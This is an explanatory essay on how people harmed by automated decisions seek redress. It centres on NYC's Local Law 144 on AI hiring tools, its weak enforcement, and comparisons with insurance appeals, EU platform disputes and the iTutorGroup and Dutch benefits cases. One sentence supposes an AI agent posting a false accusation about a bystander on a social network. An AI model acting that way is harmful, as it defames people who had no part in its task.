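New York City's Local Law 144 lets a candidate ask for a different selection process. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) calls this a right to opt out, but *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that employers don't have to offer an alternative unless another law requires one, as disability law may. Employers that break Local Law 144 risk civil penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but candidates can't sue under it.

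The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached in another way. If Nadia had applied in New York, the employer would have met the first test, since a score of 54 was enough to send her application to the unread folder. Another employer could rent the same software, give the score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion, and not have to get the tool audited or notify her. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers the way it uses the tool.

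### Thirty minutes per employer

For the paper *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for these audits and notices in October and November 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers and the employers' pages on two job sites, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

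The study doesn't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with nothing on its website may have broken it, but may also not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may also have e-mailed its notice to people after they applied, which the students couldn't see because they didn't submit applications. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, which leaves outsiders able to count the employers that visibly comply but not the violators.

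The consumer organisation Consumer Reports wrote to the employers to check the results. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audit reports that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. A missing notice can therefore be a sign that the law worked. The sample also leaned towards firms that recruit Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

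The published audits reported mostly favorable results, perhaps because employers withheld unfavorable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. A single violation that lasts all year costs at most $547,500, while publishing a bad audit could help applicants bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

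A year later, there were still few published audits. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cited a public tracker that listed 25 companies, two of which had since removed their reports. Researchers who searched more widely had found 116 audits by early November 2024, though they had considerable trouble locating them.

### Two complaints in two years

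The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, relies mainly on complaints. In September 2024, when the law had been in force for more than a year, the agency told Columbia News Service that it hadn't received any. By the end of June 2025 it had received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called 311, the city's general hotline, posing as people with a complaint about a hiring tool. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* reports that the hotline routed three of 12 calls correctly, which matches DLA Piper's figure of a 75% failure rate. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according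 to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, so they would barely have appeared in the city's statistics.

The auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. Where the department had found one problem, they found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of those who did them, the data and methods, and the way the companies posted the results. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or asked for the help available from the city's technology office.

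| Check | Examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Students' search, autumn 2023 | 391 employers | 18 audit reports, 13 notices |
| Complaints to the city, July 2023 to June 2025 | Unknown number of harmed applicants | 2 complaints |
| State auditors' test calls | 12 calls | 9 misrouted |
| City's review of published audits | 32 companies | 1 problem |
| State auditors' review of the same companies | 32 companies | At least 17 potential violations |

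The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so the count does not mean that more than half of the companies broke the law. But all 32 companies had published something. Nobody checked the employers that used a tool and published nothing, and the worst cases are likely to be among them.

The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better training, and a record of each complaint from the first call to the outcome. It refused to study why it receives so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department has that power and rarely uses it.

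WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told companies in November to expect tougher enforcement under the department's commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more staff, more money and a new research division. Algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. More inspections would probably uncover more missing audits, but they wouldn't necessarily help a rejected applicant, because the penalties go to the city.

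### Do few complaints mean little harm?

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and two complaints in two years are consistent with that. Some employers may have avoided the law by dropping their tools, as one told the researchers, and many may use software that the law doesn't cover. The violations are also mostly about paperwork. An applicant may not care that an employer posted its audit late, and she would gain nothing by complaining.

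The other explanation is that people with good reason to complain can't do so. As in Colorado, an applicant who gets no notice can't tell whether she was owed one. If she calls the hotline anyway, she will probably reach the wrong office, judging by the test calls.

Misrouted calls are a weak explanation for the low number of complaints, though. If only one complaint in four reached the department, the two it received would mean about eight attempts. Twelve calls are a small sample, and the true share that gets through could plausibly be as low as 5%, but even that would mean only about 40 attempts in a city with more than four million jobs. So if complaints are missing, it must be mostly because people never called. The hotline needs repair, but the larger obstacle is probably that applicants don't know what happened to them, or see no point in reporting it.

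The department's inference is still the weaker one. A low number of complaints could mean that there were few violations, or that there were many and nobody noticed. The review of the 32 companies helps decide between these explanations, because it found potential violations in documents anyone could read, and these had produced almost no complaints. That is good evidence that complaints fail to detect violations of this law. It doesn't show how many applicants lost a job because of biased software, which neither the students nor the auditors tried to measure.

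A large number of complaints can also mislead people about how much a system discriminates. In November 2019, customers accused the Apple Card of giving women lower credit limits than men with the same finances, and the accusation spread quickly online. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. Customers did have good reason to complain about the service, because they had struggled to get an explanation or appeal successfully.

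### When people know whom to appeal to

American health insurance shows what happens when the first two stages are almost complete. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay normally gets a written notice with the insurer's name, a reason and instructions for appealing. KFF, a health policy organisation, analysed the insurers' reports to the government. In 2023, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual policies, denied about 73 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Patients appealed about 377,000 of them. In Medicare Advantage, which provides private plans for older and disabled people, insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance.

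| 2023 | Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov claims | 73 million | 0.5% | 44% | 0.2% |
| Medicare Advantage requests | 3.2 million | 11.7% | 82% | 9.6% |

Not all of these denials harm the patient. Many HealthCare.gov denials concern duplicate bills or missing paperwork, which the doctor's office can correct without an appeal, and the patient may owe nothing. Refusals to approve treatment in advance affect patients more directly, which may be one reason people appeal them more often. Still, nearly nine in ten of those refusals went unchallenged, even though the patients knew about them and knew which company was responsible. Applicants like Nadia know much less, so it would be surprising if they complained more often.

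The 82% reversal rate for appealed Medicare Advantage refusals can't be applied to all refusals, because people with strong cases, or with a doctor willing to write a letter, are more likely to appeal. In 2023, families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an AI tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They made the same mistake by alleging that the tool had a 90% error rate because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, and nobody would know whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides on coverage.

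The KFF figures are useful for estimating how many people challenge a decision they know about. They don't separate denials that involved AI from those that didn't, so they can't show whether software makes more mistakes than staff.

The European Union has newer data on disputes with online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act, someone who disagrees with a platform's decision to remove a post, or to leave it up after a complaint, can appeal to a certified out-of-court body. This is free or cheap for the user, and the body should normally decide within 90 days. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year in the EU, and the tiny share that reaches these bodies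 is unusual.

At Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies, the success rate depends heavily on what counts as a success. It received nearly 10,000 disputes in its first months, up to August 2025, but only about a third concerned platforms and rules that it covered. It issued more than 1,500 decisions, and over three-quarters went against the platform. Many of those were default decisions, which users won because the platform hadn't supplied the disputed post. The decisions also don't bind the platform, so a user can win without getting the post restored.

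This is fairly close to a bystander's situation. If an AI agent posts a false accusation on a social network and the network refuses to remove it, the victim can use one of these bodies without knowing who runs the agent. The data are of little use for Nadia's case, because platforms have to tell users when they remove a post and why, and those users have only one company to dispute the decision with.

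### What the research has measured

Most research on AI redress consists of proposals. Scholars have divided the path to redress into stages much like the ones above and identified real obstacles at each. Their proposals include company complaint procedures with regular updates for the complainant, lawsuits by groups of victims, and explanations designed to help people spot errors. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended an AI ombudsman who would help people resolve complaints and inform the government about common harms. An ombudsman would have the same problem as New York's hotline if nobody had heard of it. The proposals are sensible, but they rarely come with an estimate of how many more people would get a remedy.

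Experiments tend to measure what people think of an appeals process rather than whether it corrects errors. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested whether different kinds of appeal would improve people's view of a social network's decision to suspend an account. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer or more accountable than having no appeal. However, a process that feels unfair could still correct most errors. The requests that researchers sent to German companies for information about automated decisions come closer to measuring results, but they show only how the companies answered.

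In a small number of cases, people did get something. In 2020 a woman who had applied to teach for the online tutoring company iTutorGroup was rejected, applied again with a later date of birth, and got an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that the company's software automatically rejected women of 55 or over and men of 60 or over. In 2023 the company agreed to settle the case by paying $365,000 to more than 200 applicants, an average of less than $1,825 each. Redress took about three years even though the software applied a simple age limit, which is far easier to prove than bias in a language model. Without the woman's second application, the other applicants might never have learned why they were rejected.

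Redress was much faster in England in August 2020. Exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades teachers had predicted for school leavers. The model lowered nearly 40% of those grades. The government abandoned the model four days after the results came out and let students keep their teachers' grades if those were higher. Every student had received a result on the same morning, could compare it with the teacher's prediction, and knew who was responsible. Even so, some had already lost their university places.

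In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm. In December 2020 the government promised each wronged family €30,000 without first requiring proof of every loss. By then some parents had been in debt for years, and many waited years more for their cases to be settled.

These cases suggest that the speed of redress depends heavily on whether victims can find each other. The English students could find each other within hours, while iTutorGroup's applicants had no reason to know that the others existed. But three cases are too few to establish this, particularly since researchers hear about successes and scandals but seldom about people who gave up early.

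### Studies that could answer the question

The most useful number would be the number of people harmed, which an employer could estimate without waiting for complaints. Suppose it rejected 20,000 applicants last year. An independent examiner draws 500 of those rejections at random, checks the CVs against the job's requirements, and finds that 25 (5%) were wrong. About 1,000 of all the rejections were then probably wrong, with a plausible range of roughly 650 to 1,450. If the employer corrected 20 decisions after complaints, redress reached about 2% of the people who should have had it, and at best about 3%. Reasonable recruiters disagree about CVs, so a second examiner should check the same sample without seeing the first one's answers.

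Test complaints could then show where people get stuck. New York's auditors tested only the hotline, but a complaint like Nadia's has to pass from the employer to the vendor and perhaps on to the model developer. Researchers could recruit volunteers with real rejections and follow each complaint through those companies. They would need at least one employer to cooperate, to see whether the personnel department forwarded the question, whether the vendor looked at its logs, and what reply came back. Using invented applicants would be cheaper, but it would waste the time of people who deal with real complaints, and a company may have no records of those applicants.

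Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to either name the vendor in their first letter or leave it out. If 20% of the letters without the name and 30% of those with it led to a proper review, researchers would need about 300 letters in each group to detect the difference reliably. The trial would be expensive, but it would test whether the effort of identifying the vendor improves applicants' chances of a proper review.

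Notices need a different kind of study, which will soon be possible in Colorado. From January 2027, employers there must write to people whom their software helped to reject. Researchers could survey a random sample of recipients after one, six and twelve months, asking whether they read the letter, requested the system's name or asked for human review, and what they got. The sample has to come from the full mailing list, because a survey of people who complained would miss those who threw the letter away. Researchers would also need a second sample, drawn from all rejected applicants, to find people who should have received a letter but didn't. The employer's records could identify these people, if the attorney general or a court required the employer to open its records.

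Finally, companies and regulators could publish what happens to complaints. The figures should include how many decisions the system took part in, how many complaints arrived, how many went to another office, and how many led to a remedy that the person received. If an office closes six complaints in 20 days each and four others are still open after 300 days, it can report an average of 20 days by counting only the closed ones. It should report the number and age of the open cases next to that average. For someone in Nadia's position, the wait that matters starts at the rejection, because the employer may fill the job before she finds out where to send her complaint.
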